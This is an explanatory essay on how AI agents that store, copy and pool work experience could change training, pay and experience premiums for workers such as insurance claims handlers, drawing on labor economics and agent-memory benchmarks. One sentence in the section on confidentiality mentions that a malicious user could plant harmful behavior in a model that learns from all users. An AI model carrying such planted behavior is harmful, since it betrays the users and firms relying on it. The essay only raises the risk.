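# How AI agents that keep and copy their work experience would affect workers

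## What would it mean for an AI agent to keep and copy work experience?

Copyable experience is what an AI agent has learned by working, stored so that other agents can use it at little extra cost. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A person's work experience, by contrast, takes years to build up, can't be copied, and leaves when the person does. Much of how firms hire, train, promote and pay people depends on these limits. If they didn't apply to agents, the effects on workers could be large, especially on young people looking for a first job.

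A claims handler who has spent twenty years settling water-damage claims for one home insurer knows more than the policy wording, which anyone could look up. She knows that a photograph cropped tight around a stain often hides an old leak, which builders pad their estimates, how a frightened customer sounds different from a dishonest one, and who in underwriting will approve an exception late on a Friday. Today's agents fall well short of learning as much as she did from the same twenty years of files. An agent that could do so might handle any single claim as well as she does, but it would be very different for the insurer to have, because its experience could be kept and copied in a way that hers can't.

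### What the handler knows

Economists call her skills human capital, which *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes as the knowledge, skills and expertise people gain through education, training and experience. Some of it is general, meaning that many employers could use it, such as her ability to read a builder's estimate or calm an angry caller. Her knowledge of the insurer's old computer system and her relationship with someone in underwriting are firm-specific, meaning that they are worth more at her present employer than elsewhere.

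Some of her knowledge is also harder to write down than the rest. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, describes codifiable knowledge as explicit rules and procedures that pass easily through manuals, books and databases. Tacit knowledge is the intuitive skill that people struggle to put into words. The policy wording is codified, while her sense of when a caller is being dishonest is tacit. She needs some tacit knowledge even to apply the policy wording to a real ceiling.

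Economists have mostly put AI on the codified side of this division. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) models machine knowledge as a perfect substitute for workers' codified knowledge, while workers build tacit knowledge through practice and feedback. The model treats codified and tacit knowledge as complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. An agent that had really learned the handler's job would not fit this model, because it would compete with what she learned through practice as well as with her schooling.

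Tacit knowledge is also part of the person who has it, as Ide's model assumes. A bank cannot repossess it, so a beginner cannot borrow against it to pay for good training. Beginners instead accept low wages in return for working beside someone skilled. In many firms, this exchange takes place within an internal labor market, a system of entry jobs, promotion ladders and pay rules partly shielded from outside competition. The handler probably started on small claims, such as burst pipes, with an older colleague checking her letters. This work got simple claims settled while preparing her to settle harder ones.

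### Copying, pooling, keeping and buying

A good is nonrival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, as with a recipe. The handler's judgment is like a recipe, but the insurer can use it only during her working hours, and an hour she spends on one claim is unavailable for any other. An agent's learning is stored in files, so the insurer can run one copy or a thousand, each with all the experience of the original. Copying removes the need to produce the experience again, but the work still isn't free, because each copy takes up computing capacity that is then unavailable for other uses.

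People can also copy experience, but slowly. In Ide's model, every beginner works for one expert and acquires that expert's skill, so the best methods spread only as fast as the best experts can take on beginners. If each expert trains five people, and each of those later trains five more, one person's methods reach 125 people in the third generation. That takes most of a century, while an insurer with enough computers could start 125 copies of an agent in an afternoon.

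Pooling what many agents have learned is harder than copying one agent. Twenty handlers with twenty years each have four hundred years of experience among them, but nobody has all of it, and they share what they know through meetings, gossip and occasional revisions of the manual. A thousand agents would get through about 83 years of cases in a month, and if each could draw on what all the others had learned, every one of them would start the next month with the benefit of all that work. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, treat the ability to duplicate improvements across a firm's agents as one difference between them and human managers handing down know-how. But while a firm can copy an agent by duplicating one set of files, pooling a thousand agents means reconciling a thousand sets that have each changed differently. The firm would also have to decide which lessons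 to spread, because a mistaken rule about leaks would spread as easily as a sound one.

Firms already keep some of their human staff's experience. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin et al., 2026) follows one correction through a customer-support system. A worker replaces an AI assistant's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The system logs both versions, a quality team turns the correction into a model answer, and software indexes that answer so the assistant can find it for similar cases. The firm can also use the two versions to train an adapter, a small add-on to the AI model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and build the adapter into the next assistant. If the worker then resigns, the firm still has a usable copy of part of her skill.

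People can read, correct or delete a model answer that is stored as text. But Ekelhart and colleagues point out that once training has absorbed the answer into the weights, nobody can separate out one worker's contribution.

Kept experience can still become outdated. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a stock of codified expertise needs practising experts to keep it current as the work changes, but the people whose practice built the stock may be the ones who stop practising. Models could generate their own practice, but the paper predicts that this will work where answers are easy to check and fail on matters of judgment, where feedback comes late and is hard to interpret. Claims handling involves both, since the insurer quickly learns whether a payment went to the right account but may never learn whether it wrongly refused an honest customer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*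 (2026) models human experience, too, as a stock that people have to maintain by doing the work. When a worker retires, however, the employer loses that whole stock at once, and an agent need not retire. The insurer could still lose its agent's experience by changing supplier, or by replacing the underlying model without transferring what the agent had learned.

An insurer that wants another claims handler with twenty years' experience must hire someone who started twenty years ago. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, stresses how much goes into training people. In many jobs, he writes, a new employee earns the employer no profit for years, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a subsidized residency. Firms pay much of this again for every recruit. A developer could pay to train an agent once and then copy it. If teaching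 a trade costs F and running an agent for a year costs r, each of n copies costs F/n + r in the first year, and the training share, F/n, approaches zero as n grows.

The research group Epoch AI has worked out a stronger version of the point. Write T for the computing power that goes into training a model and I for the computing power that goes into running it. Twice as many copies produce twice the output, so output is f(T, I) = g(T) · I. Developers can also trade one kind of computing for the other: if they divide T by some number x, they can keep output the same by multiplying I by x^c, where c measures the terms of the trade. Setting x equal to T gives

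f(T, I) = g(1) · I · T^c.

A developer with twice the chips can double both T and I, which multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, so output would roughly quadruple. This estimate ignores falling prices, and the trade works only over a limited range. But an insurer that doubles its human staff has no comparable way to make every handler better at the same time.

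### From Hanson's uploads to Patel's agents

The idea of copying a trained worker is much older than language models. Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that engineers would learn to scan a human brain and run it as software before anyone could write an intelligent program from scratch. Such an "upload" could do a person's job for wages and could decide to copy itself. In Hanson's example, copies of a contract lawyer could start work at once, without an upbringing or law school. He expected the economics of training to resemble those of software, where sellers spend a lot up front and recover it by charging well above the cost of making one more copy. He also expected wages to fall a long way, but that argument needs further assumptions about who makes the copies and how many.

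Hanson's scheme included copying and backups but hardly any pooling. Two copies start out identical and diverge as their lives differ. He mentioned merging copies only as something that might come later, once people understood minds well enough to rebuild them. He also thought copies would still have to learn on the job, because people in most occupations learn mainly by watching and working with colleagues. Even a very fast upload would therefore need time to settle into a new trade. His later book on the subject, *The Age of Em*, expands the scenario into a whole economy in which an employer trains one emulated worker and copies it a million times.

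Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, applied the argument to language models. His essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), describes a hypothetical company staffed entirely by AI. The company could copy its best engineer with the tacit knowledge intact. A central model would send out specialized copies and take back what they had learned, a step missing from Hanson's argument. Patel gave this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

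In June, Patel (2025) argued in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that the obstacle was that language models do not improve with practice as an employee does. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) They lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from their work after their initial training. He compared the usual workaround, writing better instructions, to a saxophone class in which each student makes one attempt and leaves, and the next must play from notes on what went wrong, without having practiced. He thought no amount of notes would produce a saxophonist. But if developers solved the problem, models could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", and a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. Patel thought this might amount to superintelligence even without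 further advances in the underlying algorithms.

Mowshowitz was not convinced by the saxophone analogy, because a model can take in far more notes than any student, build itself tools, and restart from the same point as often as its user likes. He and Patel disagree about tacit knowledge, specifically whether enough well-organized text can replace practice or the model's weights have to change. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as readily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that he put even odds on it happening by the end of 2028. In 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still described the ability as something in the future.

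Hanson's uploads are people, so they learn as people do, and he added the ability to copy them. Patel began instead with programs that anyone can already copy and found that they did not learn.

### Learning without copying, copying without learning

Discussions of copyable experience tend to treat three assumptions as one: that agents learn on the job, that firms can copy what the agents learn, and that the learning has no limit. Any of these could turn out to be true without the others.

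Developers usually deploy language models as copies that don't learn on the job. They train a model, freeze its weights and run as many copies as customers will pay for. The increasing returns that Epoch AI describes require only this kind of copying. Every copy has the abilities it got from training, and handling ten thousand claims doesn't make an agent better at the next one unless somebody has saved notes for it to read.

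Agents might also learn on the job without other firms gaining access to what they learned. In a 2026 essay, Patel distinguishes updating the weights that serve one customer from pooling many customers' updates in a common model. He says pooling may be technically harder, but he expects developers to manage it. Insurers may have their own reasons to refuse pooling. Ekelhart and colleagues note that an agent's memories and logs mix judgment with client names and figures, so it can be hard to keep the lesson without leaking confidential information. Some of what an agent learns is also specific to the firm and of little use elsewhere. If the learning stayed with one insurer, the agent would be something like an employee who never leaves. The insurer could run many copies in its own offices, but they would not compete with beginners at rival insurers.

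The sources disagree most about how long agents would keep improving with experience. Hadfield and Koh write that agents keep improving with more data after people would have stopped learning, and they contrast this with ordinary prediction, where extra data helps less and less. Patel doubts this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He supposes that the first thousand AI consultants each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and asks what the millionth could encounter that the other 999,999 had not. Hanson had already wondered whether uploads might become less and less able to learn after some centuries of experience, in which case it might be worth training only backups saved at a younger age. Epoch AI's model also allows for a point after which more training doesn't meaningfully improve performance on a given task. None of these views rests on measurements of agents learning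 at work, and the answer probably varies by trade. Water-damage claims are repetitive, so an agent might learn most of what it can from them fairly soon and then only have to keep up with new materials and new frauds.

Copying could still harm workers even if the agent's skill were limited. Suppose an insurer's agent never became more capable than a claims handler in her third year. The insurer would still want its twenty-year veteran for the difficult claims, but it could run a thousand copies of the agent to do the work on which she once learned her trade.

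## How well do AI agents learn from their work today?

A language model's weights normally don't change while an agent works, but developers can keep the agent's experience in three ways. The agent can write notes for later sessions to read or save programs for them to run, or the developer can train the weights on records of its work. All three methods have worked to some extent in tests from 2026. Notes and programs are the easiest to copy, but they have mostly helped with work very similar to what the agent had already done.

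### Notes, programs and weights

Suppose the agent discovers, after a dispute, that one builder charges twice for plaster, and writes this in a file before the session ends. The next claim opens a new session with the same frozen model, and the software either puts the file into the model's prompt or leaves the agent to search for it. The model behaves differently only because it reads the note, so copying this experience means copying the file. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets customers edit, export and import an agent's notes, and its system saves a version after every change, according to the company's *Using agent memory*. The agent can fail to write down what matters or to find it later. It may never open the right file, or may open it and trust a note that was wrong when it was written.

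For work with regular steps, the agent can write a program instead, check it against past cases and save it under the name of the task. A program is as easy to copy as a note, and the recipient can test it on old cases before relying on it. But it breaks when something it depends on changes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) followed the files that agents wrote while playing puzzle games whose layout and goals change from level to level. The agents abandoned 74% of the scripts they had written before a change of level. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those calls were to scripts from an earlier level, because most scripts had built-in details such as the size of the old board. When the agents did carry something forward, they usually wrote a new script that kept the general rules and dropped the old details.

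Training the weights takes more work. The developer collects records of what the agent did, finds or produces better responses, and adjusts the weights to make those responses more likely. Often the developer leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter, like the one in the customer-support example. Anyone who has the adapter and the same underlying model can run any number of copies, but the adapter won't fit a different model. Training on new work can also erase older skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) cites research in which models that learned by trial and error forgot severely over a sequence of tasks.

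### Does keeping experience help?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six kinds of work, including software engineering, disease forecasting and database queries. Each has patterns that an agent can discover only by doing the work. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that learns these quirks needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

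They ran every agent with and without its memory of earlier questions and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. The best system gained 25.4% simply by keeping the whole history of its work in the model's context, the text the model can read at one time. Special memory systems mostly did no better. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history gained 20.1% and cost $18 per run, while a system that maintains a playbook of lessons gained 8.6% and cost $63. Agents learned almost nothing on the disease task, and they often kept early mistaken beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

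*SCLATE* (2026) reports results more favorable to memory. In tests of ten models over 346 rounds, agents did better with every type of memory than with none, but add-on memory systems did not reliably beat the agent's built-in one.

Asawa and colleagues used models from early 2026, and newer ones take better notes. In the November experiments behind Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), Claude models attempted the same database task, starting a new session for each question and carrying over only a folder of notes. According to a detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses and answered more than half the time without reading them, while Claude Opus 5 mostly wrote down rules along with how it knew they were right. Notes raised Opus 5's average score from 0.564 to about 0.82 and the later Opus 5.5's from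 0.655 to 0.838, according to a Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). Small changes to the instructions mattered a lot, and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit when the researchers told it to record only its failures.

The notes an agent takes while working are partly guesses about what will matter later, and some are wrong. To address this, Anthropic released a preview of a process it calls dreaming in May 2026. Between jobs, a model reads an existing store of notes and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions. It checks the notes against the transcripts, merges duplicates, looks for patterns and writes a new store, leaving the old one intact. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the transcripts can come from several agents, so dreaming is also an early form of pooling experience.

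Anthropic tried this on an agent playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. The agent's notes put a landmark on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west. With that note, the agent fell down the same slope three times and never reached the next city. It got through after a round of dreaming corrected the note from the transcript. This is a single episode, but it shows that one wrong note can waste hours of otherwise competent work.

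A larger experiment used about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Over 128 dreaming sessions, Opus 5 agents read the files and wrote a wiki, a set of linked pages summarizing what they found. The researchers then asked 25 questions about the company. With the wiki alone, the answers met 48% of the marking criteria, up from 13% after only two sessions. Searching the original files did slightly better, at 53%. Combining the wiki and search raised the score to 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read) per question.

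A gain of eight percentage points over search is modest, and the agents used computing power to write the wiki. The benefit also depends on the question. On 24 questions about company mergers, many of which required combining several documents, 机器之心 reports scores of 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where a single document usually held the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. In both cases the agents were learning from other people's files, not from doing the job themselves.

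### Puzzles that come back

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, a 2026 benchmark by Shu and colleagues. It gives agents planned sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test their memory and whether they can combine lessons from different tasks. But Lenton and colleagues point out that its problems come from a fixed pool and appear once or return unchanged. When a problem returns unchanged, an agent can do well by remembering the answer.

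Their own benchmark generates a new version of a puzzle every time it returns. The agent has to work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. Each wrong answer costs one point, and so does each example the agent asks for, with at most eight of each. Failing the puzzle costs all 16 points. The agent works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, and a rule may disappear for a long stretch before it returns. Afterwards the researchers freeze whatever the agent has kept and set it 100 new puzzles with familiar rules and 100 with unfamiliar ones. If U is the agent's average spending and U₀ is what it spends when the researchers wipe its memory before every puzzle, then

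share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀.

If an agent spends four points per puzzle without memory and three with it, it has saved 25%. The table shows results for two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

| What carries over | Familiar rules, Qwen | Familiar rules, GLM | Unfamiliar rules, Qwen | Unfamiliar rules, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent chooses to keep | −1% | 25% | −1% | about 0 |
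| Examples it has paid for, replayed automatically | 37% | 44% | −1% | −2% |
| Tested programs, after expert instructions to keep them | 3% | 74% | about 0 | 7% |
| Programs that the software saves and reruns automatically | 65% | 81% | 3% | 5% |
| Weights trained to imitate GLM | 57% | not tried | 29% | not tried |

Agents that chose what to keep did worse than software that only replayed old examples. GLM's 25% is an average over three runs, but the paper's main table lists only 12%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ran in three different agent systems and saved nothing measurable.

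The causes were often mundane. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but its software displayed only six stored entries and picked them before the puzzle was known. It showed GLM the right rule on just 40 of 154 returns. GPT-6 Luna, using the same software, never marked an entry for use in later sessions, so none carried over.

The researchers then told the agents to write a program for each rule, test it on the examples, save it and try it first when the rule returned. GPT-6 Luna's savings rose to between 62% and 72%, close to GLM's. Qwen gained almost nothing from these instructions alone, but saved 34% when GLM also wrote its notes. So these agents could reuse experience, but someone had to tell them what form to keep it in, which an insurer would often not know in advance.

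The programs barely helped with unfamiliar rules, even though those rules shared many building blocks with the old ones. Only training the weights made a clear difference, raising the number of unfamiliar puzzles Qwen solved from 18 out of 100 to between 47 and 52. Some of this improvement came from learning to operate the agent software, since untrained Qwen could solve 31 without the software. The study mostly used fairly small models on the easiest of the benchmark's three sets of puzzles, so stronger models might benefit more from their notes.

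### Can notes replace practice?

In his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel repeats that no amount of written notes would teach someone to play the saxophone. He adds that agents limited to writing files from session to session won't do whole jobs as well as people.

The best counterargument is that agents don't have to learn as people do. Language models already learn a lot from the text they are given, and almost no employers have put everything relevant to a job into a form the models can read. With longer contexts, better search and a newly trained model every few months, an agent might perform just as well as one whose weights changed every day.

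There is good evidence that agents learn from their work when the lesson fits into words or code. One agent that Wu and colleagues studied, running on Opus 5 with frozen weights, cleared all 183 levels of 25 games that came without instructions. It scored 99.95% on a measure that compares its number of moves with that of a good first-time human player. It carried only its own files and a log of the game from turn to turn. Anthropic's database scores also support the point about retraining. Without notes, Opus 5.5 beat Opus 5 by about a third of what Opus 5 had gained from its notes.

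Continual-ARC is the best evidence for Patel's view, because training the model's weights improved its performance on unfamiliar rules, while notes did not. But Qwen was imitating GLM, a stronger model that had expert instructions, so it was acquiring GLM's ability as well as learning from its own attempts. The researchers also tried to train Qwen without a teacher and failed. The strongest agents have no better model to imitate, so their teachers might have to be people, like the customer-support worker whose corrections her employer saved.

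None of these experiments tests a skill much like playing the saxophone. In the tasks they use, a mistake such as a wrong grid or a failed query shows up at once, and a page of code can express the rule behind the right answer. Neither is true of the claims handler's sense that a caller is lying. So far, agents have been shown to keep mostly what they can write down from their own work, including things no employee had ever written down, such as which prices in a database are in cents.

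### What stops experience from piling up

More experience can make an agent worse. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair several kinds of faulty code and save instructions as it went. When the agent used one memory for everything, it did slightly worse on average than an agent that never updated its memory, because instructions that helped with one kind of repair hurt others. Filing the instructions by type of task solved most of this problem, but experience with one kind of repair then no longer carried over to another.

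Pooling experience also causes interference. In one of Anthropic's merger experiments, several agents wrote to a shared table of contract terms in a wiki and overwrote each other's entries. A legal brief based on the wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts it needed. The brief improved after Claude revised the instructions so that a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract.

Agents also have to maintain the records they keep. After about 10,000 steps of *Pokémon Red*, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one of the game's badges. It recorded every battle and item, and spent more and more of its effort maintaining these records as they went out of date. Claude Fable 5 kept about ten files, mainly of plans and tested strategies, and won four badges.

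Wu and colleagues found that agents added corrections to their notes but never removed the original claims. The most damaging errors came from values that were true on one level and false on the next. The agents' only successful fix was to make a script require a new value each time instead of storing one. An insurer's agent could do the same with repair prices, but only if it recognized that they were likely to change.

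Confidentiality limits how widely agents can share what they learn. Lenton and colleagues also trained one model on the work of several simulated users, each with 25 different rules. In this small test, the model's saving on unfamiliar rules rose from 29% with one user to 40% with two, then leveled off at 39% with four. The researchers warn that what a system keeps from one user could reach another, a risk they did not measure because their puzzles contained no private data. Patel suggests that a malicious user could also plant harmful behavior in a model that learns from everyone. Keeping each insurer's experience separate would avoid both problems but give up the gains from pooling experience.

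Separate weights for each customer are expensive to run. A chip has to load a model's weights to produce each token, and one load can serve many requests only if they all use the same weights. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to make full use of the hardware, and that one person running a private version might pay over a hundred times as much for the same work. An insurer with 50 agents working at a time would have about 2% of the requests needed for full use. Adapters could avoid most of this cost, because customers with different adapters can still share the large model underneath. Qwen's gains in Continual-ARC came from training an adapter, so at least some learning in the weights doesn't require a full private copy of the model.

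## Why does experience raise pay, and which part of it could be copied?

Suppose the claims handler earns $70,000 a year and a beginner at the same insurer earns $40,000. The $30,000 difference is her experience premium. Part of it pays for skill, and an agent with the same skill could put that part at risk. But pay also rises over a career for reasons that have little to do with skill, and an agent would affect each of them differently.

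### The earnings equation

Labor economists usually start from an equation named after Jacob Mincer, who in 1974 related workers' pay to their schooling and their years of work. With a term added for time at the current employer, a simple version is

ln w = a + bS + cX − dX² + kT + u.

Here w is the wage, and the equation uses its natural logarithm, ln, so that small changes on the right can be read as percentage changes in pay. The constant a sets the starting level for someone with no schooling or experience. S is years of schooling, and each one raises pay by roughly 100 × b percent. X is years of work for any employer. The term cX raises pay every year, while −dX² makes the raises shrink over a career. T is tenure, the years spent with the present employer, and k measures how much each of those years adds on top of what a year of work anywhere would add. The term u covers everything else,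 including talent, luck and how well the job suits the worker.

Invented but plausible values for the handler are c = 0.037, d = 0.0008 and k = 0.007. After twenty years of work, all for one insurer, her experience adds 0.74 − 0.32 = 0.42 and her tenure adds 0.14. The total is 0.56, so she earns e^0.56, or about 1.75, times as much as a beginner with the same schooling.

Nobody could work out these values from her pay record alone. Each year adds one to both X and T, so her raises look the same whichever is responsible. Economists have to compare her with people who changed employers, but people don't change employers at random, which can bias the comparison. Theodoropoulos and Singleton (2026), in *Returns to Tenure*, also warn against reading k as the value of skills learned at the firm, because several other things make pay rise with tenure.

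### Who pays for the learning

Gary Becker's 1964 book *Human Capital* uses the question of who would pay for training to explain how skill raises pay. Suppose the insurer teaches a beginner to read builders' estimates, which makes her worth $3,000 a year more to any insurer. In a competitive market, a rival would offer her $3,000 more, and her employer would have to match the offer or lose her, so it could not recover the cost of training her. She therefore pays for such general training herself, usually by accepting a low wage while she learns, and her pay later rises by the skill's full value.

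Suppose learning the insurer's old computer system also makes her worth $3,000 a year more, but only to this insurer. If the insurer paid for the training and kept the whole gain, she would leave for any slightly better offer, and the insurer would lose its investment. If she paid and received the whole gain, the insurer would lose nothing by dismissing her in a bad year. Becker concluded that they would share both the cost and the gain. With an equal split, her pay rises by $1,500, and both lose if she leaves.

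If any insurer could rent an agent that reads builders' estimates, that agent would compete with her general skill everywhere, so changing employers wouldn't help her. An agent that had learned the old computer system would compete with her only at this insurer, but her knowledge of that system has no value anywhere else. That agent might also weaken her bargaining position before it took over any of her work. The insurer pays her for firm-specific knowledge partly because she could quit and take it with her, and it would lose less by her leaving if it had a copy.

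### Good matches and deferred pay

Some people suit their jobs better than others, and workers and employers often find this out only by trying. Economists call the fit between a worker and a job a match. People in poor matches tend to leave, so most long-serving staff are well matched. They would therefore earn more on average even if nobody learned anything after the first week.

Workers also find better job matches by changing employers. Topel and Ward (1992), cited by Theodoropoulos and Singleton, found that these changes explained about a third of young American men's early wage growth. Altonji and Williams (1998), in *The Effects of Labor Market Experience, Job Seniority, and Job Mobility*, found that inexperienced workers got substantially better matches by quitting, while workers laid off after more than a year in a job lost a good match.

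An agent can't copy a match, because a match is a relationship between one person and one job. Agents therefore wouldn't reduce this part of the premium as long as the job stayed much the same. But suppose the handler is well paid because she is unusually good with upset customers, and her job changes to checking letters that agents have written. She might no longer be a good match, even with the same employer and title.

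Edward Lazear proposed in 1979 that pay could rise with seniority even if workers never became more productive. Employers can't watch everyone constantly, so they can encourage effort by paying people less than they produce when young and more when old. Suppose a claims handler produces $55,000 worth of work every year for forty years. The insurer starts her on $40,000 and raises her pay steadily to $70,000. Ignoring interest, her total pay equals what she produces. If the insurer catches her slacking and fires her, she loses the well-paid years, so she has a reason to work hard throughout. By the end she earns $15,000 a year more than she produces and would like to stay longer than the insurer wants. Lazear used this to explain why firms had mandatory retirement ages.

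The evidence for this theory is mixed. *Severance Pay, Pensions, and Efficient Mobility* (1982) points out that many employers offered more valuable pensions to people who retired early, which makes sense if older workers cost more than they produced. Stern and Todd (2000), in *A test of Lazear's mandatory retirement model*, found that pension plans and mandatory retirement tended to go together, as the theory suggests, but their estimates contradicted one of its main predictions about early retirement. David Balan argues in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission that firms made fewer of these bargains with young workers, or stopped making them, after the law banned mandatory retirement. Theodoropoulos and Singleton describe a survey in which Danish managers said productivity grew faster with tenure than wages did. Lazear's theory implies the opposite, while Becker's idea of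 a shared gain fits the managers' answers well. Deferred pay is therefore probably a fairly small part of most workers' premium today.

Agents could remove the insurer's reason for deferring pay. Software that monitors every letter and call might let the insurer check effort directly. A beginner who doubts the job will exist in twenty years would also put little value on a promise of high pay then. New recruits wouldn't necessarily be worse off, because an insurer that stopped deferring pay would have to offer more at the start.

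People halfway through such a bargain could lose a lot. After twenty years, the handler in the example has received $150,000 less than she produced and has not yet earned any of it back. The insurer could keep that money by replacing her with an agent. Firms normally have a reason not to do this, because future recruits would hear about it and refuse low starting pay. But an insurer that expects agents to do most of its future work needs few recruits, so it has less reason to protect its reputation.

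### How much is staying with one employer worth?

Economists have argued for decades about the size of k, the return to tenure. A simple regression overestimates it because good matches both pay more and last longer. In 1987, Joseph Altonji and Robert Shakotko tried to remove this bias using a long-running survey of American households. They replaced a worker's tenure in a given year with the difference between that tenure and her average over the years the survey observed her in that job. Someone observed in years one to five has an average of three, so her differences run from −2 to +2. These differences add up to zero in every job, so they can't be correlated with any quality of the match that stays constant. They estimated that ten years of tenure raised the log wage by only 0.066, or about 7%.

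Topel (1991), in *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages*, got a much larger figure. He found that ten years with one employer raised the typical American man's wage by over 25%. He first measured how fast pay grew for people who stayed in their jobs, which combines the effects of experience and tenure. He then compared the starting pay of people who entered new jobs with different amounts of experience. Since they all had zero tenure, differences in their pay should reflect experience alone. If, for example, stayers' pay grows by 5% a year and starting pay is 3% higher for each year of previous work, the remaining 2% is the return to tenure. Topel considered his estimate a lower bound because experienced people have had more time to find good matches. If better matches account for some of their higher starting pay, the method overstates the return to experience and understates the return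 to tenure.

Altonji and Williams (2005), in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, re-examined both sets of results and put the effect of ten years' seniority at 0.11, or about 12%. They attributed the gap between the earlier estimates partly to the two methods and partly to Topel's handling of the data. Topel had paired wages with tenure from a different year and had used a separate survey to remove general wage growth. They thought even 0.11 was probably too high because of the wage measure that all three studies used, but they also found that the return had probably risen in more recent data. On a beginner's salary of $40,000, the three estimates come to about $2,700, $4,700 and at least $10,000 a year.

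More data hasn't settled the dispute. Theodoropoulos and Singleton reviewed 47 studies and found estimates that up to ten years of tenure raises pay by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30%, with many between 0% and 5%. They then applied the main methods to the same British payroll records, covering 154,199 spells of full-time employment at private companies. Altonji and Shakotko's method gave a return of about 5.4 log points (hundredths of a log unit, close to percentages) after five years, 6.5 after ten and 4.4 after twenty. With methods that allow each pairing of worker and firm its own fixed level of pay, they found no clear return for most of the twenty years. The data were the same, so the difference must come from the choice of method.

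The remaining errors can go in either direction. When a firm does well, it often pays bonuses while also hiring more people. Average tenure then falls just as pay rises, which makes tenure look less valuable than it is. In German and Portuguese data, correcting for this raised the estimated return to tenure by 20% to 40%. *Tenure Profiles and Efficient Separation in a Stochastic Productivity Model* attributes about 80% of the estimated return to selection, because the jobs that last are the ones that happened to go well compared with the worker's alternatives.

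Even if the true return to tenure were close to zero, knowledge of the firm could still be valuable, because the employer might be keeping most of the gain, as the Danish managers' answers suggest. Theodoropoulos and Singleton also cite Belgian research that measured productivity directly and found that it rose with the workforce's tenure, especially in routine and less complex work. So an insurer might gain much more from copying the handler's knowledge of the firm than it paid her for that knowledge.

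### Experience that belongs to the occupation

Workers who stay with an employer tend to earn more, but much of that gain seems to come from staying in the same line of work. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, found that workers with five more years in their occupation earned 12% to 20% more, other things being equal. Once they accounted for occupational experience, time with the employer or in the industry had relatively little effect on pay.

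Other research suggests that much of the value of experience is specific to an industry. *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* finds that the return to seniority almost disappears once the analysis includes experience in the industry. Derek Neal's 1995 research on people who had lost their jobs, which Theodoropoulos and Singleton also discuss, supports this view. Those who found work in the same industry kept much of the value of their earlier tenure, while those who changed industries lost far more.

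Poletaev and Robinson, in *Human capital specificity*, scored jobs on four basic skills. They found that displaced workers' wage losses depended more on how much the mix of skills differed between their old and new jobs than on whether they had changed occupation or industry. By this account, the handler could move to car insurance claims and keep most of the extra pay her experience brings, but she would lose much more of it if she became a bookkeeper.

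Occupational skill has protected workers when an employer fails, because they could take it to another one. It would protect them much less against copyable experience, because every insurer the handler might move to could use the same agent. Developers also have the most to gain from copying occupational skill, because they can sell it to a whole industry and it probably accounts for the largest part of the extra pay she earns for experience.

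### What software has already passed on

A large study of customer support shows that software can give beginners some of what experienced workers know. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) followed 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a company selling business software, most of them in the Philippines. The company gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant's developer had trained it on past conversations labeled by outcome, giving extra weight to the best performers' conversations. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could send, edit or ignore.

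Training on these conversations let the model pick up some of the best workers' tacit knowledge, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution and how to calm someone down.

The researchers compared workers who had the assistant with those who didn't yet have it, allowing for differences between individuals and for time in the job. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved by about 30%, and the least skilled fifth by 36%. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and received slightly lower customer ratings.

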